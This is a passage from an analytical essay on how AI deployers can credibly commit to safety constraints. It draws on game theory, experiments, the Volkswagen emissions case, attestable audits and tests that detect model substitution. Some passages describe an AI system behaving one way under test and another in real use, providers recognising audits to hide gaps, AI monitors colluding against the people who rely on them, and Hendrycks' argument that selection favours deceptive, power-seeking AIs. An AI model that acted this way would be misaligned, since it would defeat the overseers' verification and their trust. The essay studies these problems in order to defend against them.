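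There is little evidence yet on how real AI systems would use such transparency. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for such games and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications.

### Other ways for an AI system to commit

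*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, surveys methods advanced AI systems might use to make credible promises to each other. A deployer could also use most of these methods to convince a customer or a rival.

| Mechanism | How it makes a promise credible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Others inspect the system's code or goals | Large neural networks are hard to interpret, and the system may have arranged a way to cheat before the inspection |
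| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system judges whether each party means what it promises | Running it may cost more than the agreements are worth |
| Network of trust | Systems vouch for others whose design or history they share | The necessary links may not exist |
| Automatic device | A simple mechanism reacts to events in a fixed way | It can't represent complicated terms or adapt to surprises |
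| Delegation | Someone appoints an agent with different incentives to act for them | The appointment itself has to be credible |
| Repetition and punishment | A broken promise costs future business | A system may be honest only while the stakes are low |

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) adds contracts, which may rely on a central authority or on "smart contracts" that software carries out automatically. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested contracts between language-model agents that bargained while navigating to a goal. Some of the contracts compiled to code, and others were in ordinary language. Contracts that the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. This suggests that AI agents can use a commitment device when somebody provides one, but an agreement in a game is much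 easier to enforce than a promise about a commercial AI system.

Better commitment can harm outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. If every shop makes this promise, each does best by charging the monopoly price, because none can win customers by undercutting the others. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, raise a similar concern about AI agents meant to monitor each other. If the agents can inspect each other's programs, they may collude more easily against the people who rely on them.

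Automatic devices can also commit people to something disastrous. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They also describe an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003 and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but trusted it. A commitment may be credible only to the extent that people can't intervene, so those who want to be believed might hand over decisions they ought to keep.

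### An AI that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study people who meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma above through AI agents. Each person first chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. "Moral" refers only to this restriction, and the AI doesn't need values of its own. Both kinds are free, and each person sees which kind the other chose before they play.

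Some people are selfish and care only about the payoffs in the table. The others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit $b$ from mutual cooperation. Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the payoffs above and $b = 3$. A conditional cooperator then values mutual cooperation at 6, more than the 5 she would get by exploiting a cooperative partner. Nobody can see which type the other person is.

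If a conditional cooperator expects her partner to cooperate with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $6p$ to her and defecting is worth $5p + (1-p)$. She cooperates if $p$ is at least one half. Let $R$ be the payoff from mutual cooperation, $P$ from mutual defection, $T$ from exploiting a partner and $S$ from being exploited. The belief threshold is

$$\kappa = \frac{P-S}{R+b-T+P-S} = \frac{1}{2}$$

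Selfish people always defect, so without AI, cooperation is possible only if conditional cooperators make up at least half of the population. If they make up 40%, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1, even though two conditional cooperators who meet would both rather cooperate.

Moral AI lets a conditional cooperator show what she will do. If her partner is a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI, he now cooperates, and the outcome is worth 6 to her instead of 1. If her partner is selfish, he exploits her, and she gets 0 instead of 1. If her partner also has moral AI, her own choice of AI makes no difference, because she would cooperate with him anyway. Let $x$ be the share of conditional cooperators in the population and $m$ the fraction of them who use moral AI. Her expected gain from using it is

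$$5x(1-m) - (1-x)$$

When nobody has adopted moral AI yet, this gain is positive if $x$ is above one sixth. The general formula for this cutoff is $(P-S)/(R+b-S)$. As more people adopt, the gain shrinks, because there are fewer partners left whose behaviour moral AI would change. Adoption stops when the gain reaches zero, at

$$m = 1 - \frac{1-x}{5x}$$

When conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, 70% of them use moral AI. Selfish people never do, because they would lose the chance to exploit others. About 15% of all encounters end in mutual cooperation, compared with none before. In about a third of encounters, a selfish person exploits someone with moral AI, and in the rest both people defect.

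### How moral AI destroys its own demand

Ao and Wu then let the population change slowly, with the type that earns more becoming more common. Only the payoffs in the table count as earnings, so the extra benefit that conditional cooperators get from cooperation doesn't help their type to spread. Applying the model's formulas to a falling share of conditional cooperators gives these results:

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Fraction of them using moral AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's average earnings |
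|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, both types earn more than the 1 they would get without moral AI, but selfish people gain much more and so become more common. This makes moral AI riskier to use, and fewer people want it. When the share of conditional cooperators has fallen to 20%, they earn slightly less than 1, but some still use moral AI because they value cooperation for its own sake. Their share stops falling at one sixth, where nobody uses moral AI and everybody defects again. Without moral AI, both types would have kept earning 1 and the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%.

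The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition favours AI systems with fewer constraints. Ao and Wu reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, people choose the constrained system because the constraint is useful to them, but using it gradually makes people who want it less common.

Ao and Wu offer no data on whether this happens or how fast. People's preferences probably change much more slowly than AI products do, so the effect on consumers may be too slow to matter to a deployer. The effect could be faster among companies, if careful ones lose market share to those that exploit them.

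The result also depends on the moral AI cooperating with everyone. Tennenholtz's program would defect against an unconstrained AI, so a selfish person would get 1 by leaving their AI unconstrained and 3 by submitting the same program. Some safety constraints could also be conditional. For example, a developer could agree to slow down only while its rivals do too, as in the pacing agreements described earlier. But a rule against helping to build biological weapons shouldn't lapse because a competitor has dropped its own.

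### Hidden choices, bypasses and refusals

Ao and Wu also consider the case where each person sees which AI their partner uses only with probability $\rho$. The cutoff in the example then rises from one sixth to $1/(6\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.5$, people stop using moral AI once conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population. A constraint that a partner doesn't see still prevents its user from defecting, but it gives that partner no reason to cooperate. Poor visibility weakens the commitment, but it also leaves more conditional cooperators in the long run, since people abandon moral AI sooner. In the example, this result holds only if $\rho$ is above one third, and Ao and Wu leave lower values for future work.

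A small chance of bypass has the opposite effect on adoption. Suppose that with probability $\varepsilon$ the restriction fails and the user can choose either action. The partner knows how often this happens but can't see when it does. The cutoff in the example becomes

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{6(1-\varepsilon)+4\varepsilon}$$

With a 10% chance of bypass, the minimum share of conditional cooperators at which people keep using moral AI falls slightly, to about 15.5%. Users benefit because they still look trustworthy but can sometimes protect themselves against a selfish partner. This suggests that a deployer may prefer a constraint that occasionally fails to one that never does, as long as its partners still trust it. Ao and Wu's result covers only small failure rates, below one third in the example. If the constraint always fails, moral AI is no different from unconstrained AI.

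Being able to refuse an unconstrained partner can remove the exploitation. If both people get 0.5 when either refuses to play, there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Each person earns 3, and a selfish person who switched to an unconstrained AI would get only 0.5. Selfish people and conditional cooperators earn the same, so conditional cooperators don't become rarer. An approver who turns away any deployer without the constraint is using the same power to refuse.

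In another equilibrium, however, only conditional cooperators use moral AI, and they refuse to deal with selfish people, who keep unconstrained AIs and deal with each other. If conditional cooperators make up 10% of the population, they earn 0.75 on average and selfish people earn 0.95, because conditional cooperators turn away so many partners. In the original model, nobody would have used moral AI at this share, so the right to refuse can even extend the decline. Buyers who want to enforce a constraint by refusing to deal with others may therefore need to act together, and in large enough numbers that suppliers can't do well without them.

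### What has to be true for the constraint to help its user

A constraint helps its user only if others can see it. Ao and Wu note that developers already publish some of their rules. OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules that neither developers nor users can override, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude has "hard constraints" alongside behaviour that customers can adjust. Google lets developers change some of Gemini's content filters but always blocks certain core harms. Someone who knows which model is in use can therefore predict only some of what it will refuse to do. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, each agent provides an "Agent Card" that describes its provider, version and capabilities but doesn't certify the agent's limits.

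Partial visibility may be enough for cooperation, depending on how cautious the other side is. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs that received imperfect signals about each other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. When programs required at least 80% confidence that an opponent deserved cooperation, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection, but at 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence could sustain cooperation at 14% transparency or less, while those that required certainty could do so only at full transparency. The exact figures depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but they suggest that a small loss of visibility could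 end cooperation suddenly.

The user must also be unable to replace the system after the partner has checked it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could replace a cooperative program with one that looks the same but defects. The other program would still cooperate, so the swap would raise the player's payoff from 3 to 5. Both players have this incentive, so both defect. Ao and Wu's random bypass is less damaging because the user can't trigger it at will.

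*Conditional Recall* (2025) lists modification after inspection as a weakness of commitments made through code. A deployer could show a customer the constrained version of a model and then run a different one. Attestation, a cryptographic statement from the hardware about which software is running, is meant to prevent this. Testing the system's behaviour is an alternative, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that it deters cheating only if the system can't distinguish a test from real use. Otherwise a deployer could supply a system that obeys the constraint only during tests.

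Finally, the constraint benefits its user only if others treat the user better because of it. In Ao and Wu's model, conditional cooperators cooperate with anyone who uses moral AI. If everyone else were selfish, the constraint would only make its user easier to exploit. Customers who don't want a refusal rule won't reward a deployer for keeping it, so the rule would become an advantage only if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer refused to deal with deployers that lacked it.

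## The case that unseen constraints bind nobody

A deployer benefits from committing to a safety constraint only if the commitment changes what the approver does. Sceptics point out that the approver acts on what it believes, so a constraint it cannot see burdens the deployer without any benefit in return. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell argued that even a very small chance of error in what the other side sees can destroy the value of a commitment.

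### A report that is almost always right

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first assumption but made the observation slightly noisy, and found that the advantage of moving first disappeared.

One change to the approval game shows this. The deployer now moves first and either locks the constraint in or removes it, and the choice is irreversible, so the deployer has a working commitment device. The approver then receives a report on whether the constraint is in place, and this report is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The payoffs stay the same, so the approver gains 1 from approving a constrained system and loses 1 from approving an unconstrained one.

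If the report is never wrong, the deployer keeps the constraint, as before, because it gets 6 instead of 3.

Now suppose the report is wrong 1% of the time and the approver is certain that the deployer will keep the constraint. The approver must then conclude that any report of removal is an error, so it approves anyway. But if the deployer will get approval regardless of the report, it does better by removing the constraint, which brings 8 instead of 6, so the approver's expectation cannot be correct.

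Suppose instead that the approver is certain the deployer will remove the constraint. It dismisses any favourable report as an error and refuses. The deployer gets 3 by removing the constraint and 2 by keeping it, so it removes the constraint, as the approver expected. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (where neither side chooses at random), and the outcome is the same as in the game without a commitment device. The argument holds for any error rate above zero, provided that either report can follow either choice.

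### Keeping the constraint most of the time

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. They showed that his game also always has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small.

In the approval game, let $p$ be the probability that the deployer keeps the constraint. The approver always approves after a favourable report, and approves with probability $b$ after a report of removal. It is willing to randomise in the latter case only if the report is as likely to be false as true:

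$$p\,\varepsilon = (1-p)(1-\varepsilon), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-\varepsilon$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the deployer keeps the constraint 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 deployments, 9,500 are constrained, and 475 of these produce a false report of removal. The other 500 are unconstrained, and 475 of these produce a true report. A report of removal is therefore equally likely to be true or false, and an approver that receives one expects a payoff of 0 whether it approves or refuses.

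The deployer must also be indifferent between its two options. If it keeps the constraint, it loses 4 whenever a false report leads to a refusal. If it removes the constraint, it gets 3 plus another 5 whenever the approver approves. The two are equal when

$$6 - 4\varepsilon(1-b) = 3 + 5\big[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,b\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{3-9\varepsilon}{5-9\varepsilon}$$

| Error rate | Deployer keeps the constraint | Approval after a report of removal | Deployer's payoff | Approver's payoff |
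|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 59% | 5.98 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 95% | 56% | 5.91 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 90% | 51% | 5.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 80% | 38% | 5.50 | 0.60 |
| One third | 67% | 0% | 4.67 | 0.33 |

With a 5% error rate, the deployer earns about 5.91, compared with 3 without commitment, so it keeps almost all the value of the commitment. Above an error rate of one third, this equilibrium no longer exists, because the deployer then gains by removing the constraint even if the approver refuses after every report of removal.

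A sceptic has two good answers to this. First, the equilibrium without commitment still exists, and a deployer that keeps the constraint while the approver expects removal gets only 2. There is also a third equilibrium close to the one without commitment, in which the deployer keeps the constraint just 5% of the time and earns about 3.07. Second, Van Damme and Hurkens apply a theory of how players settle on one equilibrium out of several, and although it selects the one that preserves commitment, other theories might not. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the reassuring part of the result to more players. They show that, except where payoffs coincide in special ways, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation survives small noise.

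The approver also has to approve more than half of the systems reported as unconstrained, and a regulator that did so openly would look negligent. It could do better by committing to refuse every system reported as unconstrained. At a 5% error rate, a deployer that believed this would always keep the constraint, because keeping it would bring 5.80 and removing it 3.25. The approver would then earn 0.95 instead of 0.90. But it would have to turn away 5% of deployers while knowing that they had all kept the constraint. It would be strongly tempted to make exceptions, so it needs a commitment of its own, as the inspector does in the inspection game.

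### How certain the approver has to be

Bagwell's argument requires the approver to be sure of the deployer's choice before it reads the report. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, consider this unrealistic. They argue that a commitment is worthless in Bagwell's equilibrium because information about it is worthless to someone who already knows what was chosen. In practice, people are nearly always unsure of the other side's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so they have a reason to look, and what they find can influence them.

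In the approval game, the approver needs only a little doubt to follow the report. With a 5% error rate, it approves after a favourable report if it previously thought there was at least a 5% chance that the constraint was in place, and it refuses after a report of removal if it thought that chance was no more than 95%. Between those limits the approver follows the report, and the deployer does best to keep the constraint. With a 1% error rate, the limits are 1% and 99%. Bagwell's result is therefore least convincing when the error rate is very small, which is where it is most surprising, because the approver would have to be almost completely certain beforehand to disregard such a reliable report.

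The doubt could come from differences among deployers. Suppose more than 5% of them would always keep the constraint, and more than 5% would always remove it. The approver can't tell which kind it faces, so it follows the report. Every deployer with the payoffs in the table then does best by keeping the constraint, so the equilibrium without commitment disappears. Knowing that a few deployers in the industry cheat helps here, because otherwise the approver would have no reason to take a bad report seriously.

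Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also work through an example in which two firms choose how much to produce. The second firm sees the first firm's choice either perfectly or not at all, and the first firm doesn't know which. The first firm commits to the larger quantity if the chance of being seen is at least three quarters, and doesn't if the chance is two thirds or less. Between those values, it randomises.

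The approval game has lower thresholds. The upper one is again 0.4. If the approver is more likely than that to see the truth, then in the only equilibrium the deployer keeps the constraint and the approver approves even when it has seen nothing. Below 0.25 the deployer removes the constraint. So conclusive inspections of half of all deployments can ensure that the deployer keeps the constraint, which a 99% accurate report on every deployment can't guarantee, because an approver that has seen the constraint for itself can't dismiss it as an error. This is a point in favour of occasional thorough inspections over constant but unreliable monitoring, although an inspection that can itself be wrong has the same problem as a noisy report.

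### What people did in an experiment

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game happens to give the leader almost the same incentives as the deployer. The leader's four possible payoffs, in units of 0.80 German marks, were 6, 8, 2 and 4, and the deployer's corresponding payoffs are 6, 8, 2 and 3. The follower, like the approver, did best by matching the leader's choice. The instructions didn't mention safety or markets, and the options were labelled only with letters.

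In the noisy versions, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. The follower read the outside, wrote down a decision and only then opened the envelope. The outside was wrong 1% of the time in one noisy version and 10% in the other. In a third version, followers saw the leader's actual choice. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same partner twice. Because behaviour in the 10% version was still changing after five rounds, Huck and Müller ran another session of ten rounds with 22 new participants.

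| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Followers who saw the signal for commitment disregarded it in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium every follower would ignore the signal and no leader would commit. Followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the leader's choice, and leaders learned that committing was to their advantage. The published version of Huck and Müller's paper, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four levels of signal quality and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

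Leaders' final-round choices were statistically compatible with van Damme and Hurkens' mixed equilibrium. There is less evidence on followers, because by then so few leaders declined to commit that followers rarely saw the unfavourable signal.

The results from inexperienced players support the sceptics more. With a 10% error rate, only 10 of 31 leaders committed in the first round. Decisions to license or buy a major AI system are infrequent, so the parties may not get ten rounds to learn that commitment is worthwhile. The students also knew the exact error rate, and no leader could influence it. A deployer that prepares the evidence about its own system has far more control over what the approver sees.

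### When looking costs something

Even a perfect report can fail if the approver has to pay a little to read it. An approver that is already sure whether the constraint is in place will approve or refuse without paying to read the report. If it approves, the deployer can then remove the constraint unseen. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer credit Felix Várdy with showing in 2004 that commitment in such games is worthless in every pure-strategy equilibrium, however small the cost. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) finds the same loss in many standard models, including those of firms competing on quantity or price. With a small cost of observation, the players earn exactly what they would if the first mover's action were invisible.

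The commitment is easier to sustain in the approval game because the game has a mixed equilibrium that preserves it. If reading the report reduces the approver's payoff by $k$, the deployer keeps the constraint with probability $1-k$. The approver reads the report 40% of the time and otherwise approves without reading it. At $k = 0.05$, the deployer gets the full 6 and the approver gets 0.90. This works for any $k$ up to one half, but as before, there is also an equilibrium in which the deployer removes the constraint and the approver refuses.

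What an approver can observe may matter more than the cost of observing it. Morgan and Várdy (2007), in *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly*, found that a small observation cost eliminates the value of commitment when the follower can observe only the leader's effort. Commitment keeps its value when the follower can observe how effective that effort was, probably because effectiveness depends partly on luck, so even a follower that can predict the effort perfectly still has something to learn. For an AI safeguard, this suggests that approvers should pay for evidence of how many attacks it stops rather than confirmation that the developer installed it, since they may think they already know that.

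*The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational. In one such model, quantal-response equilibrium, people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, more often when a mistake does them little harm. If the deployer might make a mistake, the approver has a reason to look. This is close to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's argument, and it fits the Berlin students' behavior better than perfect rationality does.

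### A public promise and a private instruction

Deployers often commit by giving someone else the job of keeping the promise. A company might appoint a safety manager and publish a contract that pays her 0.5 if the constraint stays in place and nothing if she removes it. She would keep the constraint, so the approver could approve. The deployer would get 5.5, still well above 3.

But after approval, the deployer can privately offer her 1.5 to remove the constraint. She gains 1, and the deployer gets 6.5 instead of 5.5. Together they gain 2 from the removal under any published contract, so some private deal always leaves both better off. An approver that can't see private deals should therefore give the published contract little weight.

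Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that contracts outsiders cannot see do not work as commitments, in the sense that they leave the set of equilibrium outcomes unchanged, if two conditions are met. The first is that everyone knows some contract would align the agent fully with the principal (the person who hires her), and the second is that the agent and principal value income and effort in the same way. He thought these conditions typically do not hold. A contract written for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk or motivating the agent, may then commit her as a side effect. A safety manager's pay might do this if the company set it to attract careful people and would find it awkward to change.

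The assumption about renegotiation is at least as important. Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, observe that a contract needs some friction in renegotiation to support a threat that its owner would rather not carry out. Private information can create this friction, because an agent who knows less than her employer may distrust a new offer. But renegotiation can also help commitment. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study announced contracts between principals and privately informed agents, who can always renegotiate in secret. In their model, announcements can still have a commitment effect, and the possibility of renegotiation is crucial to it.

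In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) also describe situations in which a player gains from using an agent whose terms nobody else can observe. The gain depends on whether the player gives the agent incentives or direct instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely others are to observe the delegation.

Outsiders might also draw conclusions from a company's decision to hire an agent. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates this with a bargaining game. Player 1 proposes a split that gives himself $5 and player 2 $1, or the reverse, and both get nothing if player 2 rejects it. Player 2 would accept $1, so player 1 offers him $1. In a second version, player 2 can pay an agent to respond for him. Player 1 sees the agent but not her contract, which may reward her for rejecting $1. He can reason that player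 2 wouldn't pay for an agent who would accept $1, since player 2 could do that himself, so he offers $5. By the same logic, a costly independent safety board could reassure an approver who hasn't read its terms of reference. The result assumes that player 2 and the agent can't renegotiate once play begins.

Experimental evidence goes against this reasoning. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, ran a bargaining game of this kind and found that responders who used an unobserved agent got a smaller share. Proposers expected the agent to be more willing to accept a tough offer, so they made tougher offers. An approver might similarly assume that a safety board with undisclosed terms was set up to say yes.

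Secret terms weakened commitment in a market experiment too. *Communication in Vertical Markets* (Möllers, Normann and Snyder, 2016) describes a supplier that sells to two competing firms. It would earn most by limiting sales to both, but once one firm has agreed to a price, the supplier gains by secretly selling more to the other. In an earlier experiment by Martin, Normann and Snyder, total profits averaged two thirds of the maximum with secret offers, while public contracts regularly led to the monopoly outcome. Möllers and colleagues then let participants exchange non-binding messages. Private chats between the supplier and each firm moved the quantity about halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When all three could chat together, they monopolised the market almost completely.

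That outcome is bad for consumers, but the mechanism could also help safety. A developer that promises several hospitals the same safeguard may be tempted to loosen it quietly for one of them. Meeting with all the hospitals together makes it harder for the developer to tell them different things.

Private instructions are probably a bigger problem when the agent is an AI system. The safety manager has to agree to the secret deal, and she could refuse or report it. If a system follows its deployer's latest instructions, the deployer doesn't have to bribe it, and published rules give an outsider no assurance about the instructions it received afterwards.

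### Whether competition selects against constraints

Dan Hendrycks extended this pessimism to whole markets in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that natural selection needs only variation, a way for traits to carry over, and differences in success. AI systems vary, developers copy and build on the ones that do well, and companies and militaries compete to have the most effective ones. Systems that pursue their goals with fewer restrictions should therefore spread, even if no developer wants this. He expected the most successful systems to take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

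The approval game gives a rough idea of how fast constrained systems could decline. Suppose the approver can't tell constrained systems from unconstrained ones and approves them all. Constrained systems then earn 6 and unconstrained ones earn 8, and each group grows in proportion to its earnings. If 90% of systems are constrained at the start, unconstrained ones are in the majority after eight rounds. At that point the approver expects to lose more than it gains by approving, so it refuses everyone. The constrained share keeps falling because unconstrained systems earn 3 when refused and constrained ones earn only 2.

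The best reply is that selection favours the systems that earn more, and approvers strongly influence which ones do. With a report that is 95% accurate and an approver that follows it, constrained systems earn 5.80 on average and unconstrained ones 3.25. If constrained systems start at 10% of the market, they become the majority after four rounds and keep spreading until they reach about 95%. At that point, a report of removal is as likely to be false as true, and the approver starts to ignore some of these reports. This is van Damme and Hurkens' equilibrium again, with market shares in place of probabilities. But constrained systems that start below 5% die out, because the approver disregards even favourable reports.

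Hendrycks did not claim that the outcome is inevitable. His proposed remedies include constraints on what AI systems may do and institutions that reward cooperation, both of which would change what competition favours.

But competition also rewards deployers that are good at looking constrained. If the approver keeps following the reports, an unconstrained system that gets a favourable report more than 56% of the time does better than an honest rival. A test that makes few mistakes about ordinary systems could easily be wrong that often about a system built to pass it. Where a deployer needs nobody's approval, as with a secret military system or a model it uses only internally, the comparison is between 3 and 2, and better reports to approvers won't change it.

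## Can a verifier tell whether the deployed system is the one it checked?

An inspection shows whether a safety constraint was in place when the verifier looked, but the deployer can gain by removing it at any other time. The expected fine for a removal is proportional to the detection probability $d$, so fines are a weak deterrent if inspectors always find the system in its approved form. Duclaux and colleagues showed that building the constraint into the AI system doesn't help either if the owner can swap the system unseen after the check.

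### Emissions in the laboratory and on the road

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to certify that a new car meets emission limits before the manufacturer can sell it. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the limits in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Outsiders found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels under real-world conditions, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Two were Volkswagens. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times.

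Volkswagen had sold roughly 482,000 of the suspect cars in the United States since 2008, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. The difference went unnoticed for about six years, until the university's analysis, which DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates to 2014. The company then denied the allegations for more than a year, according to EHS Today's *EPA*. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In January 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

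The threat of a very large penalty evidently did not deter Volkswagen, perhaps because it expected the official test to reveal nothing. Running that test more often would have raised the inspection rate but left $d$ close to zero. The university's researchers succeeded because they measured the cars under normal driving conditions.

Online services can also behave differently under inspection. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters found that Meta had removed scam advertisements that Japanese regulators were likely to see, instead of filtering out scams systematically. Godinot and colleagues calculate that, in a test of whether a system treats two groups equally, a company that can recognise the audit can hide a gap of one percentage point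 by altering two answers out of 400.

Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger set of questions without learning which answers the auditor will read. The company would then have to falsify far more answers to hide the same gap. The auditor could also compare some of them with the public service's answers. Their analysis is for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, so it is less clear how well the approach would work for a chatbot's refusals.

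### What attestation can prove

Attestation checks the software directly instead of drawing conclusions from its behaviour. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a version for AI safety tests. It uses an enclave, a sealed and encrypted part of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. It also uses hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anybody changes the file. The procedure has five steps:

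1. The enclave starts from a published software image. A secure chip measures its own firmware and this image by hashing them, and signs the result with a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the published image. The developer then sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted, so that neither sees the other's material.
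3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When a customer wants to use the model, an enclave loads it and shuts down if its hash differs from the audited one.
5. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the customer's prompt, the answer and the audit score. The customer can check this against the log.

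If a deployer replaced the model or retrained it to refuse less, the hash would change, and any customer who checked it would notice. For this kind of removal, $d$ is close to 1 as long as the hardware is secure, and customers can inspect every answer.

Attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave. Many safety constraints, such as classifiers and agent monitors, are separate from the model. Customers can tell when a classifier changes if the developer includes it in the attested software, but if it runs elsewhere or depends on a setting stored elsewhere, the attestation stays valid after someone switches it off. Attestation also reveals little about internal use before release, because there is no outside customer to ask for a signed answer.

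A hash also can't show whether an update repaired a safeguard or removed it. Anthropic's stricter classifier for Fable 5 would have changed the hash, just as a weaker one would. Either every routine update would need a new audit, or customers would have to accept some unaudited changes.

Users must also trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave, although users can at least use the signed measurements to reject software versions with known flaws. A developer could repeat the procedure on hardware from several vendors and let each user decide which to trust, but then a single compromised enclave could leak the model.

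The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to fit in the enclave's memory. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests of general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a graphics chip that ran the uncompressed model.

| | Enclave | Same processor power, no enclave | Graphics chip |
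|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave barely changed the scores, but it cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and, by the prices in the table, about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 times for the graphics chip comparison, but that is for the processor without an enclave. They expect an overhead of perhaps five times with graphics chips that support enclaves, but in 2025 such enclaves could not span the several chips that the largest models need.

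One proposal for getting around the memory limit is to audit a compressed copy of the model and deploy the full version, with a signed statement that the copy was made from it. But the two versions can behave differently, so the audit's findings may not fully apply to the deployed model.

### Tests of which model is answering

A customer can look for a swapped model without the provider's cooperation by studying the answers it receives. Researchers have mostly done this for models with public weights, which many companies host. A host can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of the provider's answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. Parikh (2026) reports in *Forty Questions* that the paper found 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's own weights.

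A difference between the deployed system and the one the verifier checked doesn't prove cheating, because honest providers compress models, change their settings and add instructions. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, identified models by asking them for random numbers and strings. On pairs of models that were different enough to tell apart, when 30% of answers came from a substitute model, their method detected it 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. But it also found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, so punishing every such difference would harm many honest providers.

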